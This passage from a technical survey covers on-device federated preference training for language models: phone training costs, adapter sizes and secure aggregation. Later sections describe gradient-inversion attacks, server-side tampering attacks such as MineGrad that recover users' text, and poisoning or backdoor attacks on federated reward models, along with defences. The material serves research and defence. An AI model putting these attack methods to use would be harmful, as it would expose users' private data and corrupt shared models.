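On every long run, the phone loses about half its speed. It starts at 166 tokens per second, but as it heats up, iOS apparently lowers the clock frequency to stop it getting hotter. About half of the slowdown comes in the first six minutes, and the speed settles at 83–89 tokens per second a little over half an hour into the run.

Pausing to let the phone cool doesn't speed up training. With a one-second pause after every step, the phone ran cooler but finished 8–9% fewer steps per hour. With a two-minute rest after every ten minutes, it finished 11–12% fewer. An idle phone recovers nearly all of its speed within six minutes, but the only temperature signal iOS gives to apps took 26 minutes to return to normal, so an app that waited for it would stay idle much longer than it needed to.

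At the settled speed, training takes about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. These are the runs on battery power, each with three passes through the user's history:

| Records in history | Starting charge | Time | Share of a full charge used | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 | 85% | 1.74 h | 47% | all |
| 550 | 100% | 3.07 h | 80% | all |
| 987 | 100% | 3.63 h | 93% | 55% |

Keeping the phone on a charger solves the battery problem, but training runs 5–10% slower. An ordinary background task on this phone loses access to the GPU within seconds, so the training app has to stay open with the screen on. An owner could leave it running overnight but couldn't use the phone for anything else while it runs. Android restricts background work less.

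### What the adapters learned

Geyko and colleagues measured the time and energy of training on one task, but measured its benefit mostly on another. The long runs used product reviews, where the adapter learns to predict a user's rating. In a separate server test, personal adapters reduced the average rating error from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, but the test had only about one question per user, so it is weak evidence of what hours of training achieve.

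The clearest gain was in movie tagging, where the model predicts which tag a user would give a film. Training adapters on the phone raised accuracy over all questions from 36.6% to 48.6%. But users with long histories contributed many of the questions, and the average gain per user was only 2.7 points. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Training on the median user's 36 records took three minutes.

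On a server, training on a user's own history raised accuracy across all questions by 12.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for another user's history, so most of the benefit came from personalization. Phone and server adapters reached almost the same accuracy. The other tasks benefited little, with news categorization rising from 80.5% to 81.1% and two writing tasks getting slightly worse. These results give little reason to expect much improvement for the user with 20 pairs, although a history of movie tags differs from a set of preference pairs.

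### One round of FedGD

Kim and colleagues have each client take 30 local steps on batches of 16 pairs, or 480 pairs per round. If each answer with its prompt comes to 500 tokens, a reward model processes

480 × 2 × 500 = 480,000 tokens

At the iPhone's settled rate, one client would need about 1.5 hours and 19 kJ, or 35% of a full charge, to train the 3-billion-parameter model for one round. Kim and colleagues also put adapters on six matrices per block, while Geyko and colleagues adapted two. Adapting seven matrices cut the iPhone's speed by 17–26%, so the round may take closer to two hours.

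For the earlier example of a 400-token Reddit post with two 40-token summaries, the binary selector would cut a round from 1.3 hours to 43 minutes.

Kim and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2-0.5B, which has about a sixth as many weights. If training time is proportional to model size, a round would take about 15 minutes. On Song and Tang's phone, a training step took 17.96 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.85 seconds with the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model therefore took 4.7 times as long, compared with the factor of about 6 that size alone would predict. Using that ratio as a rough guide, the round would take 19 minutes and use about 7% of a charge.

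A reward model might do somewhat better than this. Song and Tang trained their models to predict text, so the last layer had to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. In a small model, that layer is a large part of the computation. A reward model needs only one number per answer, and a selector needs only the scores for A and B at the end. DPO can't skip this work, because its loss depends on the probability of every token in both answers.

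### What the phone sends

The phone returns only the adapter, whose size follows from the model's dimensions. For a matrix with d inputs and k outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (d + k) weights. Qwen2-0.5B has 24 blocks, and in each block Kim and colleagues adapt these matrices:

| Matrices | Inputs and outputs | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|
| query, output | 896 and 896 | 2 × 14,336 |
| key, value | 896 and 128 | 2 × 8,192 |
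| gate, up | 896 and 4,864 | 2 × 46,080 |

That makes 137,216 weights per block and 3.29 million in total, or 6.6 MB at 16 bits per weight. Uploading them at 10 megabits per second takes about five seconds, which is negligible compared with 15 minutes of training. The same kind of adapter on SmolLM3-3B would be about 23 MB, which is also easy to send.

### Fifty turns each, or at most one

Kim and colleagues' training runs for 400 rounds with five clients per round. With 40 clients, each phone takes part 50 times on average. The 3-billion-parameter model then requires 75 hours of training and 17 full charges per phone. The 0.5-billion-parameter model requires 12 to 16 hours, about three or four charges, and roughly 660 MB of traffic per phone.

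FedGD spreads this work unevenly. Once it has found the groups, it samples them equally, so a member of a five-client group takes part three times as often as a member of a 15-client group. Users with minority tastes would use the most battery on the shared model.

With 10,000 phones, the same 2,000 turns would involve at most a fifth of them, mostly once each. The server could also pick more phones per round, and even at 100 per round each phone would get only four turns. Training would then place almost no burden on each phone. However, the private weights would be less well trained, because in pFedDPO and FedPDPO a phone trains them only during its own turns.

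Adding users doesn't reduce the work each phone does for regrouping. With 50 validation pairs per client, FedGD's ten regroupings require each phone to download a total of 264 MB and run forward passes on 2 million tokens. A forward pass takes about a third as long as a full training step, so the 3-billion-parameter model would need about two hours, longer than a single turn of training. A server with many users would probably regroup only a sample of them.

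A larger population doesn't make training finish sooner either, because the rounds must run one after another. At 1.5 hours each, 400 rounds of the larger model take 25 days without a break. If phones were free for only one round a night, training would take 13 months. At least 24 rounds of the smaller model could fit into an eight-hour night, so its training could finish in under three weeks if no phone dropped out or ran late.

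The user with 20 preference pairs could make one pass through her data, about 20,000 tokens, in under four minutes even with the 3-billion-parameter model. FedGD's 30 local steps would repeat each pair 24 times. Taking fewer steps would be faster but might make the shared model a worse starting point for personal fine-tuning. After training, ten steps of personal fine-tuning at FedGD's batch size would take half an hour at this model size, and the 240 steps used for the real annotators would take 12 hours.

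### Slower phones

*MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes training software for Android phones that runs inside an ordinary app. It apparently uses the phone's main processor, since support for hardware accelerators is still planned. On an iQOO phone, a training step with Qwen2.5-0.5B took 107 seconds for eight examples of 128 tokens each. On a Huawei nova 9 Pro, a step took about 290 seconds.

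These figures make the 15-minute estimate look like a best case. The table applies each measured rate to the 480,000 tokens of one FedGD round:

| Phone | Model size | Seconds per 1,000 tokens | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | 3 billion | 11 | 1.5 hours |
| iPhone 17 Pro (estimated) | 0.5 billion | about 2 | 14–19 minutes |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | 0.5 billion | 15 | 2 hours |
| iQOO 15 | 0.5 billion | 105 | 14 hours |
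| Huawei nova 9 Pro | 0.5 billion | 285 | 38 hours |

The comparison is rough because batch sizes, example lengths and weight precision differ, and Song and Tang timed only single steps on the iPhone 15 Pro Max. Still, a gap this wide is a serious problem for federated averaging. The server can wait for the slowest phone, which leaves the faster ones idle most of the time, or drop slow phones and lose the preferences of people with cheaper or older devices.

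Much of the gap seems to come from software. The iQOO 15 is a recent high-end phone, but it takes nine times as long per token to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the iPhone 17 Pro takes to train one six times as large. Memory use also varies widely. For the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Geng and colleagues measured peaks of 8 to 9 GB, while Song and Tang needed 0.57 GB with a quarter as many tokens per step.

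Geng and colleagues also ran a three-month test close to a real deployment, in which 28 students used a health assistant that learned from their smartwatch records by training on their own phones at night. GPT-5.5 judged the answers and rated the personalized models above the untrained one on all five kinds of question. But the app created the training examples by filling templates with each student's statistics, so the models may have improved mainly by learning what a good answer looks like, which one shared model could also have done.

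### Starting from another user's model

One way to reduce training on the phone is to begin with a model that already suits someone similar. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Never Start from Scratch*, do this with a system called XPerT, in which users upload their personalized models and a new user downloads the closest match:

1. The server gives 50 prompts to each uploaded model and to the original model.
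2. A larger model with 8 billion parameters reads both sets of answers and describes how their style differs. The server turns its internal state into a list of numbers, each measuring one trait such as formality.
3. The new user's phone runs the same large model on her own texts, one layer at a time to save memory, and gets a list of the same kind.
4. The phone downloads the model whose numbers are closest to hers and trains it further.

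On a Pixel 9 Pro, training Qwen2-0.5B from the original model took 26.4 minutes. Starting from a model whose training data was 90% in the user's style took 4.4 minutes, but the reported 83% saving excludes the 12-minute search for that model. Including the search, XPerT takes about 16 minutes and saves 38%. At 70% similarity, it takes about as long as training from the original model, and at 50% it takes longer. The larger Llama-3.2-1B saves more, about 65% including the search at 90% similarity, because the search is short compared with training. A phone that trains repeatedly on the same data would need to search only once.

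In these tests, each user wrote in a single style, and the pool contained a model for that style. Real users may have no close match in the pool. Geyko and colleagues ran a test with another user's history, and the result suggests that a badly chosen model adds little.

XPerT also gives users less privacy than federated averaging does. The server receives a complete model from an identifiable user and has to run each model separately, so secure aggregation can't hide it. Wang and colleagues consider the risk minimal because training data is hard to recover from a model. *MobileFineTuner* also objects that the software behind XPerT sends the user's data to a server to prepare for training, although Wang and colleagues describe the data as staying on the phone.

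XPerT could match users' policies after DPO because it compares the text that models generate. Reward models don't generate text, so matching them would need a different test, perhaps comparing their scores on a fixed set of answers.

### Producing an adapter without training

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) train one that reads a few examples of a user's writing and outputs an adapter for that user, so the phone never runs a backward pass.

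The design reuses the language model already on the phone. A small shared adapter turns this model into an encoder, which summarizes the user's examples as a vector. Small networks then convert the vector into the personal adapter's A and B matrices for each adapted layer. For Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and a rank-4 adapter, the extra parts have 14.1 million weights, or about 28 MB at 16 bits. The phone can delete them after generating the personal adapter, which has only 0.63 million weights. At rank 32, the extra parts grow to 177 MB.

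Augenstein and colleagues gave each method eight examples per user and scored the text it wrote by its word overlap with the user's own (ROUGE-1, here on a scale of 0 to 100). With Gemma 3 and rank-4 adapters, the results were:

| Task | One adapter for everyone | Fine-tuned for each user | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 33.06 | 33.27 | 34.08 |
| Reddit posts | 26.68 | 26.84 | 27.70 |
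| Titles of academic papers | 41.23 | 41.29 | 41.74 |

The hypernetwork's gains are small but consistent, and on product reviews it helped 77% of users, compared with 60% for fine-tuning. Given another user's examples, it scored only 31.93, below the adapter shared by all users, so it uses the personal information. The fine-tuned adapters were trained for only two steps, which is realistic for someone with eight examples but makes them a weak baseline.

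Geyko and colleagues have shown that gradient training is feasible for small language models on a new iPhone. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on eight examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 90 seconds. Augenstein and colleagues justify the design by calling gradient training infeasible for language models on phones. Their objection is stronger for models that nearly fill the phone's memory before training starts.

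Someone still has to train the hypernetwork on many users' data, which takes more computation than training an adapter. Augenstein and colleagues propose doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server designed to keep the operator from reading its contents. This means users' data leaves their phones, whereas federated averaging keeps it there. The researchers also expect the method to work badly for unusual users, because it can only combine patterns it has seen in other people. They expect that only fine-tuning would significantly improve results for these users.

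A hypernetwork that takes preference pairs and outputs an adapter for a reward model would resemble FedVPA-GP's encoder, except that it would output weights instead of 32 numbers. It could suit the user with 20 pairs if her tastes are fairly common. Augenstein and colleagues tested only writing tasks, so it is unknown whether the hypernetwork would learn preferences.

### Federated runs on real devices

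Most of these measurements were made on one phone at a time. *EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran complete federated training on four models of Android phone and a small NVIDIA computer, the Jetson Orin Nano. It excluded iPhones because iOS kills background apps that use a lot of memory. It used 100 clients, 20 for each type of device, with ten taking part in each round. The tasks were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions with correct answers, so the experiments did not test training on conflicting preferences.

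Federated averaging helped on such tasks. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, rose from 56.0% to 59.3% when clients trained alone and to 66.6% with federated averaging. Training centrally on pooled data gave 68.1%.

Training took a lot of time and memory, even with a small model and short questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, federated averaging took 66.9 hours to reach 77% accuracy, while SplitLoRA took 1.5 hours. In SplitLoRA, clients run only the first block of the model and send its activations to the server, which runs the rest and returns the gradients. SplitLoRA also used a third as much memory, and it was the only method that could train a 1-billion-parameter model on these devices without running out.

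The exact times are hard to trust because the published tables contradict each other. On HellaSwag, with the same model and no disturbances, one table implies 1.1 hours for federated averaging and 7.6 hours for SplitLoRA, while another implies 158 hours and 4.7 hours. The runs may have differed in length, but they reached almost the same accuracy.

Comparisons within a single table are probably safer. Federated averaging on ARC-Easy took 20 hours when all 100 clients were Jetsons and 156 hours with the mixed set of devices. When 30% of clients dropped out during HellaSwag training, the time rose by half but accuracy hardly changed. However, HellaSwag accuracy was only about nine points above guessing, so it had little room to fall.

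SplitLoRA saves the phone most of its work by giving the server more information. Geyko and colleagues note that an attacker can reconstruct the original text from activations as well as from gradients. With preference data, the server would also have to know which answer the user preferred, because it computes the loss at the end of the model.

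## Secure aggregation and what a single update reveals

A phone computes its update from the user's preference pairs, and the server can sometimes reconstruct those pairs from the update. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. That sum is enough for FedBis, but FedBiscuit, FedVPA-GP and FedGD also collect information about each client that a sum can't provide.

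### The gradient from one preference pair

Suppose a client trains only the last layer of a reward model and leaves the rest frozen. The frozen part turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of features h, and the last layer computes the score w · h from its weights w. The reward margin is then m = w · (h⁺ − h⁻). The loss −log σ(m) changes with m at a rate of −(1 − σ(m)), and m changes with w at a rate of h⁺ − h⁻. The gradient for one pair is therefore

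∇loss = −(1 − σ(m)) (h⁺ − h⁻)

The factor 1 − σ(m) is a single positive number, so the server can use the gradient to find the direction in which the chosen answer's features differ from the rejected answer's. If h⁺ is (2, 1), h⁻ is (1, 3) and w starts at zero, the margin is 0 and the gradient is −0.5 × (1, −2) = (−0.5, 1). The server knows that w was zero, so it can multiply the gradient by −2 to recover the exact difference, (1, −2). For other starting weights, it can narrow the length of the difference to at most two possible values.

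A server that knows the prompt and both answers can compute their features itself, so it needs only the gradient's sign to learn which answer the user chose. If the user had chosen the other answer, the gradient would point the opposite way. Jiang and colleagues, in their work on private DPO, prove a similar result for a whole language model. Reversing a choice changes the DPO gradient along only one axis, and the text alone determines that axis.

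Taking more local steps doesn't necessarily hide the choices. With frozen features and plain gradient steps, each step adds positive multiples of h⁺ − h⁻ to w, so after 30 steps the total change is still a weighted sum of these differences. For the user with 20 pairs and a model with 896 features, such as Qwen2-0.5B, a server that knows the texts has 896 equations for 20 unknown weights. It can normally solve for all of them, and the sign of each weight shows which answer she preferred in that pair.

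This calculation is harder with updates from real clients, because they train adapters throughout the model, which changes the features during training, and the Adam optimizer rescales every weight's update separately. A server also wouldn't normally know a prompt that the user typed on her phone. The calculation is most worrying when the texts are public or when the company's own servers wrote the two drafts.

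### Recovering the text

A server that doesn't know the text can try to reconstruct it from the gradient, an attack called gradient inversion. In a linear layer, the weight gradient is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes multiples of its own input vector. If a batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, those vectors span only part of the space. An attacker can compute the vector for each word in the vocabulary and check whether it lies in that part.

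This check fails if the gradient contains even a little noise. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace it with a gradual search for vectors close to the right part of the space. They attacked Gemma-3-4B after one training step on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the word overlap between the recovered and original passages (ROUGE-1, where 100 is perfect):

| Standard deviation of added noise | One passage | Batch of eight |
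|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

In a separate test, noise at these levels barely affected the trained model's accuracy. A client that trains on one short passage at a time would need much more noise to hide that passage, but batching several passages helps a lot once there is some noise.

Kalikman and colleagues used the gradients of the full model. An adapter reveals less to the server, because a rank-8 matrix exposes at most eight combinations of the token vectors. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) measured the difference on Llama-2 7B with batches of four short sentences. Its attack scored 96.6 on word overlap with full gradients and 55.7 with a variant of LoRA. Overlap in pairs of consecutive words fell further, from 93.1 to 36.3. LoRA thus hides the order of the words better than the words themselves, and a few recovered words,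 such as the name of an illness, could be enough to harm someone.

Other adapters can leak almost all of the training data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored above 99 with batches of up to 128 sentences. Their attack identifies words through a bottleneck adapter placed directly after the word embeddings, and they say it doesn't directly apply to LoRA. FedPDPO also has a bottleneck adapter, but it comes after the model's last layer and never leaves the phone.

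Meerza and colleagues can also use the gradient of a classifier's last layer to estimate how many examples in a batch had each of two labels. This count would be useless against FedBis, because its clients enter every pair once in each order, so A and B are correct equally often whatever the user prefers.

These experiments differ from a normal round of preference training in ways that favour the attacker. As *AEGIS* (2026) points out, standard text-recovery attacks assume that the client takes one local step on one small batch, whereas a FedBis client takes 30 steps. The texts in these experiments are also much shorter than a preference pair. With 16 examples of 480 tokens each, a batch has 7,680 tokens, far more than the 896 dimensions of Qwen2-0.5B. The token vectors normally span the whole space, so checking which words lie in it rules out none of them. An honest server would probably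 struggle to reconstruct whole conversations from such a round.

A dishonest server can recover text more easily because it supplies the model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) tampers with both the frozen base model and the adapter. It gives each position in the text its own large marker values and sets the adapter's A matrix so that each column of B's gradient isolates the token at one position. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens per layer, so four layers revealed a 16-token text almost perfectly. With 64 texts in a batch, the attack still recovered 42–52% of the tokens.

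The tampered model is useless for its real task, so a phone could detect the attack by testing the model before training, or by comparing the base model with a published copy. Sami and colleagues argue, however, that users rarely watch background training and that the server needs only one round. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) similarly found that LoRA alone doesn't prevent leakage in image models. In their attack, the server tells clients to train extra position weights.

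### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov et al., 2017) introduced the best-known protocol for hiding individual updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out in the sum.

Suppose three clients have the updates 4, −1 and 3. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 10, clients 1 and 3 share 5, and clients 2 and 3 share 2. They send:

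- Client 1: 4 + 10 + 5 = 19
- Client 2: −1 − 10 + 2 = −9
- Client 3: 3 − 5 − 2 = −4

The server adds 19, −9 and −4 and gets 6, the same as 4 − 1 + 3.

In practice, each client does this for every weight in its adapter. Two clients only need to agree on a short secret, from which both generate the same long list of masks. They exchange public keys through the server, but the server can't compute the secret from them. Clients also round their weights to whole numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value looks completely random. FedAvg's weighting still works because each client multiplies its update by its number of preference pairs before masking it, and sends that number as one more masked value.

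Phones often lose their connection during a round. If client 3 drops out before sending anything, the server's total is 19 − 9 = 10, but the correct sum for clients 1 and 2 is 3. The extra 7 comes from the masks they share with client 3. To allow for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any group above a set size can rebuild the key from its shares, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their shares of client 3's key, which the server uses to rebuild the masks 5 and 2 and subtract them.

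This creates a new problem if client 3 was only slow. When its −4 arrives late, the server already knows both masks and can work out the update, −4 + 5 + 2 = 3. Each client therefore also adds a private mask, which no other client knows, and splits it into shares as well. The other clients reveal their shares of the private mask if a client finished, or their shares of its key if it dropped out. Honest clients never reveal both for the same client, so an update that arrives late stays hidden.

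Masking adds a modest amount of traffic. Bonawitz and colleagues report that it increases the data sent by a factor of 1.73 when about 1,000 clients each send a million 16-bit values. At a similar ratio, sending the 6.6 MB adapter from the iPhone calculation would take about 11 MB. The number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, so later versions of the protocol pair each client with only some of the others.

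### When the server lies about the other clients

Secure aggregation protects an update only if the server doesn't know the rest of the sum. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, points out that a server could invent the other participants. If the server runs clients 2 and 3 in the example, it knows their updates are −1 and 3 and can subtract them from the total of 6 to get client 1's update. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues allows for some clients working with the server, but Gilbert notes that it still relies on the server being honest about who takes part. To prevent this attack, a phone would need an independent way to check that the other participants are real devices.

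The server can also cheat with real clients by sending them different models. Sami and colleagues sent their crafted adapter to one target and an adapter with A = B = 0 to everyone else. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so the other clients returned exactly zero and the sum was just the target's update. The attack recovered all the words in 16-token texts and about 80% of those in 32-token texts, and it worked equally well with 25 and 100 clients.

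Clients can prevent this by generating their masks from both the shared secret and the model weights they received. If two clients have different models, their masks won't cancel, and the server gets a meaningless sum. This works for FedBis, where all clients train the same selector. FedBiscuit sends different selectors to different groups, so its clients could use this defense only within their own group.

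In Sami and colleagues' tests, limiting the length of each client's gradient also stopped the attack, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not. This is plausible because the crafted model produces gradients so large that the noise barely changes them unless the client shrinks them first.

### Gboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known product trained this way. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes training a network with 1.4 million weights to suggest the next word. Phones took part only when they were charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Each of the 3,000 rounds combined between 100 and 500 updates, and about 1.5 million phones contributed.

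Later rounds were much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models, with a typical round of about 6,500 phones. All of them had a differential privacy guarantee, but only two also used secure aggregation. Even at Google, federated training did not by itself prevent the server from seeing a single phone's update.

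A sum over only a few clients can still reveal a lot. In the earlier example, the server knows the texts and receives an update to a last layer with 896 weights. If five clients have 20 pairs each, their sum contains 100 unknowns, so the server can still solve for every choice. With 6,500 such clients, there are 130,000 unknowns and the server cannot solve for them. The experiments on preference data mostly use five or ten clients per round.

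Google has since moved some of this work to trusted hardware. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which phones encrypt their data and upload it. Only approved programs running in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected server Augenstein and colleagues propose for training their hypernetwork, can obtain the keys. In 2025 Google described using the design in Gboard to find commonly typed words that were missing from its dictionaries. Phones no longer have to stay online together to exchange masks, but users' data leaves the phone, and users have to trust the chip and the people who check the programs.

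Gboard shows that phones can train a small shared model at a very large scale, but not whether users would supply enough comparisons or how well training works when users have opposite preferences.

### Systems that need more than a sum

pFedDPO and FedPDPO work with secure aggregation in the same way as FedBis, because the server uses only an average and the personal weights stay on the phone. The systems that group or describe users are harder to protect.

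FedBiscuit's server needs each client's individual losses to group the clients. With three selectors and seven regroupings, it collects 21 losses from each client. A dishonest server could also use these losses to learn about a user's views. For example, it could send a selector that always picks answers supporting one political party, and the user's loss would show roughly how often she prefers those answers too.

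Training leaks information too, because the server needs a separate sum for each selector's group. When the server draws five of the 53 clients, in about three-quarters of rounds at least one of the three groups has exactly one participant, so that group's sum is a single client's update. With five selectors instead of three, the chance that a given participant is alone in her group rises from about 20% to about 41%.

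FedGD has the same problem while it is looking for groups. With five clients and four groups, three groups have only one client each whenever all four are represented. Clients can report only the index of their best-fitting expert, which reveals less than a list of losses. But in Kim and colleagues' simulation, that index was enough to identify a user's taste on both questions.

In Koo and colleagues' FedVPA-GP algorithm, the server receives a summary of each client's preference vector and sends these summaries to the next round's clients, so they also reach other users' phones. The vector comes from the same difference in features that the last-layer gradient exposes. Averaging over many pairs hides any single choice, but the method works only if the average still shows what the user generally prefers. Masking the adapter updates would not protect this vector.

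### Getting group totals without knowing the groups

The simplest improvement is to use larger rounds. If 100 clients take part and there are three groups of similar size, a group is extremely unlikely to have only one participant. Each client's group would still be visible to the server.

Clients could hide which group they belong to by sending a list with one slot per group. Each client puts its update in its group's slot and zeros in the others. Suppose clients 1 and 3 in the earlier example belong to group A and client 2 belongs to group B. Their lists before masking are (4, 0), (0, −1) and (3, 0), and the server learns only the total, (7, −1). The server also needs the number of clients in each group, which the clients can send in the same way. If a group has one participant, the server sees that update but not whose it is.

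With four experts the size of FedGD's 6.6 MB adapters, each client would have to download and upload about 26 MB per round, plus the overhead of masking. It has to download all four because requesting only one would reveal its group. Every client therefore receives the same models, so clients can use the check against a server that sends different models to different clients.

FedGD could no longer sample groups equally, because the server wouldn't have access to each client's group. The server could instead choose clients at random and then give each group's average equal weight. But with only five of 40 clients per round, it would miss a given group of five about half the time, so this also requires more clients per round. FedBiscuit would have to give up equal group sizes, because a client that chooses its own group can't check whether that group is full.

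A similar method could replace FedVPA-GP's individual vectors. The server would send out two cluster centres, and each client would add its vector to the total for the nearer one. The server could update the centres from these totals, and if clients also included squared values, it could calculate each cluster's variance. Clients could then use these two distributions as their prior instead of a list of other clients' vectors. When training the policy, the server would use the two centres in place of individual vectors. This loses the differences within each cluster, but FedVPA-GP already pulls every client towards one of two points.

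Trusted hardware could run the original systems with fewer changes. The protected program would receive the losses or vectors, assign the groups and release only the combined models. With any of these methods, the rest of the server has no access to individual updates, so it can't inspect them for signs of manipulation.

### What the finished model still reveals

Secure aggregation hides each client's update but doesn't stop the shared model from memorizing training data. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) tested for memorization by giving trained models part of a training text and measuring how well they completed it. LoRA reduced this leakage but also slowed training.

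Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one client or one record by adding noise, usually after capping the size of each contribution. More noise protects better but makes the model worse. Jiang and colleagues harm the model less by adding randomness only along the axis that carries the user's choice. They measure protection by a number ε, where reversing one choice can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The ε values add up each time training reuses a pair, which matters for a user with little data. If her phone repeats each of her 20 pairs 24 times in one FedGD round, an ε of 0.1 per use becomes 2.4, and the maximum factor rises from 1.1 to 11.

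## Poisoned clients and the defences against them

A server that never sees users' preference pairs can't check whether they were labelled honestly. A poisoned client can train on false data, or send an update that doesn't come from training. The attacker might want the reward model to give higher scores to answers that praise a product or attack a political party. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that poisons a federated reward model. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, from federated training on example answers, and from preference data on central servers.

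### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) describe attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their access to devices. An untargeted attack makes the model worse for everyone. A targeted attack changes its behaviour only on chosen inputs, such as questions about one politician. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, such as a particular phrase.

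An attacker who only taps the wrong answer deliberately needs no technical skill or knowledge of the model, because the phone's software turns the false labels into an update. An attacker who breaks into that software can see the shared model whenever the server selects the phone, and can send back any update they choose.

False labels have a more limited effect. When a client trains only the last layer of a reward model, as in the earlier example, reversing a label changes that pair's gradient by exactly h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. At a margin of 2, one false label offsets about seven correct ones. But if only 10% of the labels on a pair are false, training settles at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and the model still ranks the pair correctly.

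To reverse a ranking, attackers therefore need only a majority of the labels on that kind of question, not of all labels. This is hard for a choice like formal versus warm, which comes up in many users' pairs, but much easier for a subject few people ask about. If only 20 honest users out of 10,000 have pairs about a local election, 30 false clients could outnumber them.

### Limiting one client's influence

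Suppose ten clients each return a change to one model weight. Nine honest clients send +1 and an attacker sends −10. The average is −0.1, so a single client has reversed the direction of training. The usual defences change how the server combines the updates:

- Clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the attacker's −10 becomes −1 and the average is 0.8.
- The median takes the middle value for each weight, here +1.
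- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, which also gives +1.
- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours, again +1. Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen this way.

After clipping, the attacker has about as much influence as a client who labelled every pair falsely.

Clipping doesn't help if the attacker can exaggerate how much data it has, because each client's weight in the average depends on the number of pairs it reports. If the nine honest clients have 20 pairs each and the attacker reports 1,800, the average is −0.82 even after clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting each client's data was very effective against false data. In preference training, such a limit would discard little real data, since few users will have more than a few dozen pairs.

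Secure aggregation interferes with all these defences because it hides individual updates from the server. Phones could clip their own updates before masking them, but a manipulated phone would skip that step unless the protocol required it to prove that it had clipped its update.

Small rounds weaken the median too, because it works only when most of the clients in a round are honest. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws five clients per round, attackers hold a majority in fewer than 1% of rounds. Over FedGD's 400 rounds, however, the chance of at least one such majority is about 97%. *FedVal* (2023) likewise notes that in rounds of 30 clients, attackers can by chance exceed the share that a defence is built to withstand.

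### The same ten numbers

Suppose seven clients send +1 and three send −1. The median is +1 and the average is 0.4. Clipping updates to a length of 1 changes neither, because no update is longer than that.

If the three clients are attackers, the correct result is the honest clients' average, +1. The median gives this value, while the plain average is 0.6 too low. If the three are honest users who prefer warm answers, the correct result is the average of all ten numbers, 0.4, and the median is 0.6 too high. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

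The median would also undermine FedGD, which relies on opposite tastes cancelling out. The median discards the minority's updates, so nothing would be left to cancel the majority's.

Jiang and colleagues describe this problem in the November 2026 paper that also introduced reference drift. Their example compares a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both could produce the same updates, and the researchers write that no existing method handles this. They suggest two partial remedies:

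- A small set of trusted "anchor" clients shows the server what normal updates look like, and the server filters out updates that point in a very different direction or are much larger.
- The server checks clients' preferences on prompts where it already knows the safe behaviour.

A defence that uses anchors depends on which anchors are chosen. If they all like formal answers, the server will reject users who like warm ones. Checks on safe prompts could catch a client that prefers instructions for making a weapon to a refusal, but they can't be used for formality, where there is no agreed right answer. Jiang and colleagues accept that neither remedy solves the underlying problem, and their experiments include no attackers. They also propose treating clients as hostile if their preferences are too far from a shared starting assumption, which means deciding how unusual an honest user's preferences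 can be.

Some theory supports keeping the plain average. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when attackers can only falsify labels and clients' data differ enough, the average's error is within a constant factor of the best possible. In its experiments, robust rules didn't always do better. Since clipping reduces a manipulated update to roughly the strength of false labels, clipping and then averaging seems a more sensible default for preference data than the median.

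### Benchmarks of defences

The largest comparison of defences, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10). The table shows percentage accuracy on the digits, averaged over the attacks that manipulate updates. Clients took several local steps per round.

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
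|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 45.8 |
| Median | 85.9 | 59.7 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 |

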